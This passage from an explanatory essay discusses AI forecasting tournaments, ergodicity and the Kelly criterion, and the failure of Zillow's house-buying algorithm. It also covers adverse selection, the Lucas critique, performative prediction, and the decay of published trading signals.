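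Some ForecastBench questions also test judgment more than others. A computer generates the "dataset" questions from templates, using data such as economic statistics and share prices, which have long histories from which forecasters can calculate frequencies. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these as well. But ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than that price. None had demonstrably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Much of a good score on market questions may therefore come from other people's judgment, which the price already reflects.

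On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. A Texan hobbyist built the winner in less than 150 hours. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies likewise calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

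He used to think that programs would struggle because they lack a feel for how things tend to go, but he now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment because the full analysis would take them too long. A program can do a week of this research in half an hour and find past frequencies for almost every part of a question. If he is right, some of the cases Knight called estimates are unique only as wholes, and much of the judgment in them was a way to save time on analysis.

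### What tournament questions leave out

The manufacturer has to decide what to ask before he can estimate anything, whereas a tournament entrant receives a question with its possible answers already listed. For example, a Metaculus question about where March 2026 would rank for global temperature offered four ranges, the last of which was "outside top 10", so the ranges covered every possible result. If events make a question meaningless, the organisers can annul it and nobody loses points. A manufacturer building an extension has no such protection if his product becomes illegal halfway through construction.

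Question writers also choose questions they can settle. They can ask whether a company will deliver a given number of cars by June, but would struggle to settle whether its new management is any good. Tournament results therefore cover a selected set of uncertain events, probably those with better statistics.

Forecasts are also hard to use for decisions because the manufacturer has to compare building with not building, and he will only ever observe one of them. Organisers can ask conditional questions and cancel those whose condition is not met. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts the blog consulted in late 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at such questions than the top superforecasters,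 and would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory. He wants to know how the extension would affect his sales, but firms tend to extend their factories when their order books are already full, so high sales afterward partly reflect the demand that led them to build.

A factory also lasts for decades, whereas a season of the Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest horizons. A 2022 tournament provides evidence on somewhat longer ones. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk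 Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, roughly three years later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. This comparison does not show whether either group was accurate enough to guide an investment.

AI forecasters have not existed long enough to build such a record. Their owners can test them on old questions using only the information available at the time, whereas humans would remember what happened next. But Metaculus's review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, casts doubt on claims of superforecaster-level accuracy that rest on such tests, because later information easily leaks into the research. Asking a hundred ten-year questions at once wouldn't fully solve the problem either. A single war or financial crisis could affect most of the answers, so they would amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials.

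### Refusing to give a number

In July 2026 a blogger asked an AI forecaster about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that after five minutes the forecaster put the chance of halving the American rate by 2040 at 7%. The reasons it gave were fifty years of failed vaccine research and people's likely reluctance to take precautions against a mild illness. It added that nobody routinely counts colds in the United States, so even a success might be hard to prove. The reasons are sensible, but nobody has yet measured how often events happen when such a program gives them a 7% chance 14 years ahead.

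The essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* argues against giving narrow probabilities in such cases. Its author thinks the hardest part of reasoning about the distant future is often finding the right question. "Will humans be extinct in 1,000 years?" is ambiguous if our descendants exist only as software. "How heavy is phlogiston?" has no answer, because the substance that chemists once thought burning things released does not exist. Other questions may have answers that nobody has yet conceived. The essay therefore suggests dividing one's belief among yes, no and whatever one's model of the world may have missed.

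The author would set the size of that share by looking at how long someone has studied the topic and how many successful predictions they have made. This is Knight's grouping by judge again. It works less well for an unprecedented event, because the person's successful predictions were about other events.

Readers of the essay made two good objections. One was that doubt about a model is a reason for optimism only if what one would believe without the model is reassuring. The manufacturer faced the same problem when he had to guess his chance of success if his reasoning was unsound. Another reader thought that people should name the assumptions whose failure would break their model, to make the doubt specific. The author replied that he meant doubt about whether the model's concepts will turn out to matter at all. A list of assumptions stated in those same concepts may not capture that doubt.

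The usual reply to anyone who refuses to give a probability is that their decisions imply one anyway. Telling the Future makes this argument, which is related to Friedman's objection, when it says that whoever decides is implicitly forecasting. A donor considering the project to end colds can't leave her money in the third share, since she must either give it or keep it. But she only needs to compare the project's chance of success with a threshold. If the project deserves support at any chance above 2%, she can say that the chance is somewhere between 4% and 30%, refuse to be more precise, and give. If it deserves support only above 10%, that range doesn't settle the matter, and she must either narrow it or find a rule for choosing without a single number.

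## A repeatable coin gamble and a decision taken once

Even someone who knows the exact probabilities needs a rule for acting on them. The lender used expected value. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, studies a gamble in which expected value is a very poor guide, although the gamble involves no uncertainty in Knight's sense. A player stakes all her money on a fair coin. Heads raises her wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. She then tosses again, staking all the money she now has.

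### The average player and the typical player

A player who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen by another 5%, to $110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. In a long series, about half the tosses are heads, so a typical player loses 10% every two tosses, or about 5% a toss.

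After 100 tosses, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting sum. The median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting sum, which turns $100 into 52 cents. Collins simulated 10,000 players in *Ergodicity economics*, and 86% of them finished with less than they started with, while the richest held 70% of all the money. More than half of the theoretical mean comes from games with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 games.

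Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average across many players at one moment. Writing xᵢ(t) for player i's result at toss t, the condition is

lim (1/T) Σₜ xᵢ(t) = lim (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ(t)

as the number of tosses T and the number of players N grow without limit. Suppose a player with unlimited credit always bets the same amount, winning $5 on heads and losing $4 on tails. Her winnings per toss are ergodic, because both averages are 50 cents. Wealth in Peters's gamble is not ergodic, because the amount at stake depends on all the earlier tosses.

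### Training a program to play

Suppose the player can choose what fraction F of her wealth to stake. Her expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per toss, which is largest when F is 1. A program that learns to maximise expected wealth should therefore stake all its wealth on each toss, and it will usually lose nearly all of that wealth.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm on 100,000 games of this gamble, then had it play 100 more, each of 1,000 tosses. Starting from 100, the median result was 0.00025. Staking everything on every toss would have been far worse, so the program had learned a somewhat more cautious rule. The mean of the 100 games was 115. When they played a million games with the same rule, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample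 included a few enormous wins. The program had learned to get a high average using a rule under which almost every individual player loses.

The repair is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each toss adds either ln(1 + 0.5F) or ln(1 − 0.4F) to the player's log wealth. Over a long game the average of these additions settles at its expected value, much as an insurer's yearly count of fires does. Her long-run growth per toss is therefore

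½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

This is largest when 0.1 − 0.4F equals zero, so she should stake a quarter of her wealth. The bracket is then 1.0125, and its square root is about 1.006, so she gains about 0.6% a toss. If she stakes more than half, the bracket falls below 1 and she loses money in the long run, even though each toss has a positive expected return.

Peters acknowledges that gamblers have known this rule as the Kelly criterion since 1956. When Collins simulated it, 95% of players were ahead after 1,000 tosses.

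Baumann and colleagues then trained the program on increases in log wealth, and the median result rose to 5,645. They had chosen the logarithm themselves, so they also tried to infer a suitable transformation from data. They recorded one game played with everything at stake and estimated v(u), the typical squared change in wealth when wealth is u. From this they calculated

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

which stretches or compresses the scale of wealth until a toss moves the player about equally far at any level. In this gamble the change is proportional to wealth, so √v(u) is proportional to u, and the integral of 1/u is the logarithm. The method can thus arrive at the logarithm without anyone supplying it. The median with the learned transformation was 17,517. Results varied between training runs, so this doesn't show that it is better than the logarithm, but it clearly repaired the original fault.

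A program can therefore learn to handle non-ergodicity of this kind, though the evidence from outside the coin game is thinner. Baumann and colleagues also tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. After they lengthened one link of the arm by half, the ordinary algorithm scored close to the minimum, while the modified one still succeeded. They averaged over only five runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method and two others, and reports that researchers have so far applied all three only to relatively simple environments.

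The learned rule also depends on the coin's payoffs staying the same. If the payoff for heads fell from 50% to 30%, the player should stop playing. If she kept staking a quarter of her wealth, she would lose about 1.6% a toss.

### What economists dispute

Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of the repair in 1738, long before Kelly. He argued that people value money by its usefulness, or utility, and suggested the logarithm as one way to measure it. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin even once. Expected utility theory in economics grew out of this idea and allows each person to have a different utility function.

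Peters thinks economists reached the logarithm for the wrong reason. In his view, they assumed ergodicity without noticing, found that people didn't behave as predicted, and attributed the difference to psychology. He argues that an average over all possible outcomes would matter to one person only if she could share her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs neither ergodicity nor parallel universes. It ranks probability distributions, and it can be applied to a choice that one person makes only once. They also give an example in which maximising growth is bad advice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Under the first, her wealth falls to a thousandth of its value every round, which leaves her with less than a cent.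 Under the second, it rises tenfold each round with a probability of 0.9999 and otherwise shrinks by a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The second gives her a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million. But the unlikely loss is so large that it pulls the expected growth rate below that of the first process, so someone maximising growth would choose the first.

The objection is sound, even though its numbers are absurd. A growth rate describes what happens to people who play long enough to hit the bad rounds, and someone who plays only three rounds will probably never hit one. Peters's earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), assumes that a person regularly faces similar gambles. His argument is therefore weakest for isolated decisions, although his warning about averages still applies to a program that has to play many rounds with one person's money.

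An experiment in Copenhagen has not settled the dispute. Its participants chose more cautiously when gambles multiplied their wealth than when the same people faced gambles for fixed amounts, as Peters had predicted. Doctor and colleagues point out that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly drawn choices out of 312 in each condition. Participants could not have worked out the probabilities of their final payment, so a dislike of unknown odds may explain their caution.

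### When the coin itself may change

Paul Davidson, an American economist who followed Keynes, used the word "non-ergodic" to make a much stronger claim. INET's *A response to John Kay's essay on the state of economics* describes the assumption about economic history that he rejected, which is that existing parameters have already determined the future. If they had, past data would be as good as a sample from the future. An article from the Australian group ERA explains that the uncertainty Davidson had in mind would remain even if people were cleverer or did more research, because their irreversible decisions together create the environment they act in.

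Davidson's critics object to his use of the term "ergodic". A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date, which is a different property from ergodicity. For example, a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. A player draws one and keeps it for life. Before the draw, every future toss has a 50% chance of heads whatever its date, so the process is stationary. But it is not ergodic, because her own share of heads will approach 90% or 10% rather than the 50% found across all players. Her past tosses are still an excellent guide to her future ones. Similarly, sales that grow by a steady 3% a year are non-stationary but easy to predict. Davidson needed a term for processes that change in ways the past does not reveal, and neither "non-ergodic" nor "non-stationary" means that.

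O'Donnell (2016), in *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique*, finds that a simple ergodic model lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach ascribes to ergodic processes. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, compare the word "ergodicity" to a shibboleth, which members of a party use and outsiders tend to find empty. Averages can still be useful when the classical conditions fail. Kamihigashi and Stachurski, in *Seeking ergodicity in dynamic economies*, note that many economic models violate those conditions, and they work out others under which sample averages still converge.

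Kirstein, in *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics*, argues that a mathematical model must be non-ergodic to describe novelty that arises within the economy. Even if he is right, a non-ergodic model need not describe such novelty. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but its only possible outcomes are heads and tails.

Davidson claims that past averages may fail to estimate future ones and that no stable law governs how they change. The first part of the claim describes distribution shift. A modeller can answer the second part by proposing a wider model in which the changes have their own probabilities, such as a financial crisis every twelve years on average. Neither side can prove its case, because there is only one economic history to examine. For a learned rule, it makes little practical difference whether no law of change exists or the changes happen too rarely for anyone to estimate the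 law.

### Selling the only plant

The English economist George Shackle focused on the act of deciding. In a series of books that began in 1949, he rejected the use of probability for business decisions, a position that *Decision Making under Uncertainty* defends. He called a decision crucial if making it destroys the conditions in which it was made.

A firm that makes paper sells its only mill to start producing batteries. The buyer now has the mill and its customers, and the skilled workers have found other jobs. If the batteries fail, the firm cannot return to where it was and choose again. Even if they succeed, it cannot repeat the experiment, because its entry has changed the battery business. An average over many attempts by this firm would therefore include attempts it can never make.

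A learned rule can still work when a decision is irreversible. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a direct route through a crowd, with a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip, or a slower, safe route. Counting the time lost, the direct route earns about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, and from the 23rd trip on, the safe route has the higher expected total. A program can learn this if its designers first let it lose thousands of simulated robots. The paper firm has only one mill, and a simulation of its decision would need to include the battery market's response, which the directors don't know.

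Shackle's followers have also argued that probability is irrelevant to a single case, and that simple thought experiments about how people would respond can test this claim. Callahan (2015), in *Logical, psychological, and normative theories of choice under uncertainty*, objects that Shackle's followers sometimes confuse how people reason with how they should reason. Directors who ignore the odds when they sell their only mill may be making a mistake.

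Even if the directors knew the odds, the best choice could differ between owners. Suppose the mill is worth $10 million, and the battery business has an even chance of being worth $25 million or $1 million, for an expected value of $13 million. An investor with small stakes in a hundred such firms whose outcomes are independent can expect to gain about 30%. A family whose whole fortune is the mill has an even chance of losing nine-tenths of it. A rule trained to maximize the average result across firms would recommend the sale every time, which is good for the investor but may be terrible for the family.

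### Pooling money and pooling evidence

The investor in this example has turned Peters's average into something she can receive. Peters writes that an expected value corresponds physically to pooling and sharing among many people. Even a small group can benefit. If three players each stake everything on a separate coin and divide the total equally after every toss, their shared wealth grows by about 1.6% a toss in the long run. Each of them would lose about 5% a toss playing alone. If all three bet on the same coin, sharing makes no difference and they still lose about 5% a toss. Collins makes the same point about a population in which each member's number of children depends on the gamble. The population keeps growing if each member tosses a separate coin, but it dies out if they all depend on one.

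People can also pool evidence. No other firm has made exactly the paper firm's decision, but others have left one industry for another. Suppose the directors find 200 of them, of which 60 prospered. Five of the 200 went into batteries, and three of those prospered. The wider group suggests a 30% chance of success and the narrower one 60%, but five cases are very few. Statisticians compromise between the two with a method they call partial pooling. If s of the n closest cases succeeded and the wider group's rate is m, a simple version of the estimate is

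(s + k × m) / (n + k)

The number k is larger when success rates differ less between industries, and a larger k keeps the estimate closer to the wider group's rate. With k at 15, the estimate is (3 + 4.5) / 20, or 37.5%. Even if no firm had ever moved into batteries, the formula would still give an estimate of 30%, the wider group's rate.

This is a good reply to the claim that a unique decision has no relevant statistics. A forecaster's record similarly pools different questions answered by the same person, and the lender's formula pools borrowers even though no two were identical. But the directors must choose the comparison before they know which choice gives the answer they want, and they must include firms that failed and disappeared. As with factory extensions, the record may mislead them if their reason for moving also affects whether the move is profitable. Firms that all moved during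 the same boom also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

Pooling records can produce a bad rule even when the data are plentiful. Suppose half the players of Peters's gamble have a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the other half have one that lands heads 40% of the time. Their combined record looks like that of a fair coin, so under a rule fitted to it everyone would stake a quarter of their wealth. That is wrong for every player, because those with the better coin should stake 70% and the others nothing. Baumann and colleagues warn of the same problem with a robot that may work in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. They conclude that it should learn a policy for the place it is in. A player can learn which coin she has by watching a few hundred tosses before she raises her stake, but the paper firm would learn its own odds only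 after selling the mill.

Shackle's argument also counts against pooling some of the cases. If each firm that enters an industry changes it, the fiftieth entrant faces 49 competitors that the first did not, so the first entrant's success is poor evidence of what the fiftieth can expect.

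## Zillow's house-buying programme and markets that react to a rule

A firm that buys thousands of houses can change the market it buys in. In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, launched Zillow Offers, a programme to buy houses for cash, renovate them and resell them at a profit. Zillow closed the programme in November 2021 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence on why it failed is mixed, although Fortune (2022) blamed a "trigger-happy algorithm".

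### How Zillow set its prices

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer's estimate of what a house is worth today. Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives a median error of 2.65% for houses listed for sale and 7.26% for other houses. On a $300,000 house those errors are about $8,000 and $22,000, and half the estimates miss by more. The larger figure is probably more relevant, because Zillow told Fortune that most of the houses it bought were not yet on the market.

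Investors who later sued Zillow say that specialist analysts originally helped set its offers. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some places, and the investors allege that this cut out the pricing expert (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, 2022). A later order in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), describes a more damaging allegation, that managers started a scheme called Project Ketchup because Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 houses a month and had fallen behind its competitors. They allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

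At the time, Zillow attributed the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. Zillow (2026) has since argued in court that it first revealed the manual overlays on 9 and 17 November 2021. The existence of the overlays therefore does not seem to be in dispute, though their effect is.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut its staff by about a quarter. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter.

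The house-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, up from $320 million in 2020. It sold 15,436 houses, nearly three times as many as the year before. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per house sold, before interest. Zillow had at first been too optimistic about prices, but it then seems to have become too pessimistic. It sold its remaining houses faster, and at much smaller losses, than it had expected. It had warned of write-downs and further losses of up to $569 million, and the year's write-downs came to $408 million.

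### Competing explanations for the losses

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. On Zillow's 2021 earnings call, he explained that the company had wanted to be a market maker, which earns a margin on each trade, rather than a firm that bets on prices. To do this, it needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead.

Forecasting a house's future price is harder than estimating its value today, and buying more houses does not make it safer. Errors about individual houses partly cancel, as an insurer's do, but if the whole market ends up 5% below the forecast, Zillow loses on every house. The houses it sold that quarter went for about $387,000 on average. At that price, the 9,680 it bought were worth about $3.7 billion, and a 5% error would cost $187 million. Zillow also had far fewer housing market turns than individual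 houses to learn from.

Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes the chief economist of the research firm Zonda, who blamed the pandemic for breaking housing models, which would make Zillow's problem one of distribution shift. Zillow also said in its filings that it was short of capacity to renovate and resell houses, so it held them for longer. The investors allege that Zillow had made the shortage worse by cutting what it paid contractors.

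The overlays could explain much of the loss even if the algorithm did not fail. On a $387,000 house, a 7% overlay adds about $27,000, which is most of the $31,000 write-down. But 7% was the maximum, and it is unclear how often managers used it. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that the Supreme Court declined the company's appeal in October 2026. *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* (Corso, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed later that month to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true, and the settlement does not establish that they are. But if managers raised the algorithm's prices to buy more houses, Zillow's losses are weak evidence about how the algorithm would have done on its own.

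### Opendoor's attempt at the same business

Opendoor, another American company that buys and resells houses, stayed in the market. Its *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) shows that the company bought 8,241 houses in 2025, down from 14,684 the year before, and made a net loss of $1.3 billion. Larsen (2026), in *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report*, attributes $933 million of that loss to paying off debt, which had little to do with pricing houses.

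Kaz Nejatian, who became Opendoor's chief executive in September 2025, thought the company had gone wrong by acting like "an asset manager trying to predict the economy" (Meenan, 2025, *Opendoor Floats Plan to 'Rebuild' During Q3 Earnings Call*). Like Barton, he wanted his company to be a market maker. Opendoor tried to resell houses faster, so that prices had less time to depart from its forecasts. It also expanded a product that pays the seller some cash at once and more later, which puts less of Opendoor's own money at risk.

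For a while this seemed to work. The share of Opendoor's houses on the market for more than 120 days fell from 51% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% in the second quarter of 2026. In its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026), published in August, the company said it could become profitable without a recovery in the housing market.

Three months later the figures were worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Opendoor bought 4,865 houses in the third quarter and sold 2,728. The share of its houses on the market for more than 120 days doubled to 18%, and the company wrote down their value by $53 million. Management admitted it was behind on its goal of positive adjusted net income by the end of the year.

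The write-down is only about 2% of the $2.57 billion of houses Opendoor held, so this is far from a repeat of Zillow's collapse. Opendoor's survival suggests that a house-buying business does not have to end as Zillow's did. But Opendoor has yet to show that it can grow quickly and make a lasting profit, and buying houses much faster than it sells them exposes it to the same danger Zillow faced.

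### Owners choose which offers to accept

A buyer can lose money even if the market doesn't change and its model is right on average. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and the model is equally likely to value it at $270,000, $300,000 or $330,000. The average estimate is correct, so tests on past sales would show no bias. The buyer offers whatever the model estimates, and the owner, who knows what the house is worth, accepts only offers of at least $300,000. The buyer therefore pays $300,000 or $330,000 equally often, an average of $315,000, and loses an average of $15,000 on each house it buys.

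This is adverse selection again, with house owners in place of insurance buyers. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied companies of this kind before Zillow's failure. They argue that hard-to-price assets such as houses attract fewer middlemen than cars, which are more alike and easier to price. As Stanford GSB describes it, they found a trade-off in data from 2013 to 2018 between acting quickly, which attracts owners, and valuing each house accurately. A quick valuation can miss things the owner knows about, such as a noisy neighbour. Amit Seru, a co-author, was not surprised when Zillow gave up the programme.

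Owners do accept somewhat less for a quick sale, which is how the business can make money. Suppose they will take 5% less than the house is worth, and the buyer offers 5% less than the model's estimate. The three possible offers are $256,500, $285,000 and $313,500, and the owner accepts only the last two. The buyer pays $299,250 on average and gains $750. If owners accepted all three offers, it would gain $15,000. Because owners reject the low offer, the buyer loses nearly all of its margin, even before repair costs.

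### The Lucas critique

The buyer could try to learn from its own purchases. In the first example it overpaid by $15,000, so it might lower every offer by $15,000. But its offers would then be $255,000, $285,000 and $315,000, and the owner would accept only the last. The buyer would still overpay by $15,000, because the correction changes which offers owners accept.

The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People's behaviour depends on the policy in force, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Lucas was criticising the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments, and household spending was one of his examples. Suppose all past tax cuts lasted a single year, and households spent 30 cents of each extra dollar. A model fitted to those years would predict the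 same response to a permanent cut, but households that expect to keep the money every year might spend 90 cents.

If y is spending, x is the size of the tax cut and λ is the policy in force, the relation is

y = F(x, θ(λ))

where θ is the share of the extra money that households spend. The old data show what θ was under the old λ. Collecting more years of one-year tax cuts would measure that number more precisely, without revealing what it would be under a permanent cut.

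Lucas's remedy was for economists to estimate what people want and what they can do, which a policy is less likely to change, and then work out how they would act under the new policy. For the house buyer, this means assuming that owners accept any offer at or above the true value. The buyer can then calculate, before trying either discount, that $15,000 will not stop the losses and that $30,000 will. It can also predict that owners will accept only one offer in three at the larger discount, instead of two in three.

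This partly answers the claim that rules fitted to the past cannot cope with a new situation. The buyer can predict the effect of the $30,000 discount even if it never occurred in the data. But the prediction's accuracy depends on the assumption about owners. Some will sell cheaply because they are getting divorced, and others will refuse a good offer because they grew up in the house.

### Predictions that change what they predict

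Perdomo and colleagues brought a similar problem into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. The Zestimate may be an example, since owners can look it up before they set an asking price.

Engineers often deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest cases. If the model itself causes the changes, retraining may change the data again. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear when people use the model with those settings. Each round of retraining picks the settings that fit the last round's data best:

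θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

Loss measures error, so lower is better. The process settles if it reaches a stable point, which is a model that fits the data it produces.

Suppose the outcome equals 100 plus half the published prediction. A first prediction of 100 produces an outcome of 150. The retrained model predicts 150, which produces 175, and the next prediction, 175, produces 187.5. The distance to 200 halves each time, so the predictions converge to 200. If the outcome instead equals 100 plus 1.2 times the prediction, a first prediction of 100 leads to outcomes of 220, then 364, then about 537, and the predictions grow without limit.

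Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best settings, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. In the example, the loss is squared error and γ equals β, so the condition is that ε must be below 1. This holds for a slope of 0.5 and fails for 1.2.

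The result also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of these conditions fails. Suppose an app predicts whether a bridge will be jammed, and drivers avoid the bridge when it predicts a jam. The bridge stays clear, the retrained app predicts that it will be clear, and the drivers return. The app alternates between two wrong answers forever. A constant prediction of one half would have a smaller squared error, but retraining never reaches it.

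*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also converge to a stable point that is the worst available choice. Suppose a shop stocks s units of a new food at a total cost of $½s². The more of it customers see, the more they want it, so they will pay $0.75s a unit. With 8 units, the shop charges $6 each, takes in $48, spends $32 and makes a profit of $16. Its learned rule treats the $6 price as fixed, and at that price the best stock is 6 units. The price then falls to $4.50 and the profit to $9. Further retraining shrinks the stock and the profit towards zero. The rule fits each round's data perfectly but leaves out the effect of the shop's own stock on the price.

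Researchers have since extended the theory. Its original conditions suit neural networks badly, because their loss is not a simple bowl-shaped function of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as reacting to the model's predictions rather than its parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest can make the process settle in more cases, including some where people react against a prediction. If the outcome is 100 minus 1.2 times the prediction, for example, predictions swing ever more widely under ordinary retraining, but settle at about 45 if each one is the average of the last two rounds' outcomes. Averaging does not help if the slope is plus 1.2. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops ways to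 measure the statistical uncertainty that remains during repeated retraining.

These results answer one version of the objection that markets react to rules. A learned rule does not necessarily fail when the market reacts to it. But the theory assumes a fixed D(θ), so that the same model would always provoke the same reaction, and it therefore does not cover people who change how they react.

### Trading signals after publication

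Financial markets are a harder test, because people make money by reacting to a rule. A trading signal is a measurable fact about a company, such as a recent rise in its share price, that has predicted its later returns. Once researchers publish a signal, other investors can trade on it. If they buy the shares that the signal links to higher returns, the price rises at once, leaving less to gain later.

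David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They followed 97 published signals through three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A signal that earned 10% a year in the first period would have earned about 7.4% in the second and 4.2% in the third.

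The first drop probably reflects luck in the original data, since researchers who try many signals tend to publish those that happened to do well. Readers of the published paper cannot have caused it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned about the signal from the paper. Some investors may have found it earlier on their own, so the division between the two causes is not exact. The signals kept some of their value, particularly among shares that are costly to trade.

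Language models may produce new signals of this kind. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used twelve OpenAI models, released between 2021 and 2025 and each trained on text up to a fixed date, to score the outlook for roughly 7,000 American companies. Companies with higher scores tended to have higher returns over the following month, even after the researchers controlled for share valuations and other standard predictors. The link was stronger for companies that many analysts follow, so neglect by investors does not explain it well. Lehner and Lopez-Lira suggest that investors instead have difficulty combining information scattered over many documents.

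If they are right, the signal should weaken as investors use language models to do that reading cheaply. Their tests cover years when few investors could do so, so the result is a poor guide to what someone would earn by following the signal now.

### Reactions a rule can learn

A house buyer can learn how owners select among its offers by recording which ones they accept and what the houses later sell for, and by varying the offers on purpose. If it adds 3% to a random tenth of its offers and takes 3% off another tenth, it can measure how acceptances and losses depend on how much it offers. It can study its own effect on local prices similarly, by buying heavily in some cities and lightly in others. According to Fortune, Zillow had probably helped to bid up prices but was unlikely to have moved the national market alone.

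This kind of learning can be slow. Zillow had to wait months to find out what a house would sell for, and it committed about $3.7 billion in a single quarter. A company that grows more slowly would lose less while it learns. The obstacle is practical, and managers who rush can make it much worse.

A trader can also learn about decay for a signal that nobody has published yet. The 97 earlier signals suggest that it will lose more than half its value. The paper firm pooled cases in the same way when it looked at companies in other industries, and the method works here if investors treat the new signal roughly as they treated the old ones.

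Some new reactions can be predicted from familiar motives. Suppose someone builds a website that shows every house to two buyers at once, whose models are like the one above but make independent errors. The owner takes the higher offer if it is at least $300,000. Of the nine equally likely pairs of estimates, five have a highest offer of $330,000 and three have a highest offer of $300,000, so the average price paid rises from $315,000 to $318,750. A rule fitted to single offers would not account for this increase, but an economist could calculate it before the website opened.

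That calculation still requires somebody to think of the website. An owner might also respond with a new kind of contract, or neighbours might persuade a city to forbid such purchases. Until someone thinks of a response, neither the buyer's records nor its model of owners includes it. Randomly varying the offers would not reveal it either, because an experiment measures only how people choose among responses they already know. The buyer can retrain its model once the response appears in the data, but by then it may own several thousand houses bought at prices that assumed nobody would respond that way.

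## Powered flight and whether opportunities are discovered or created

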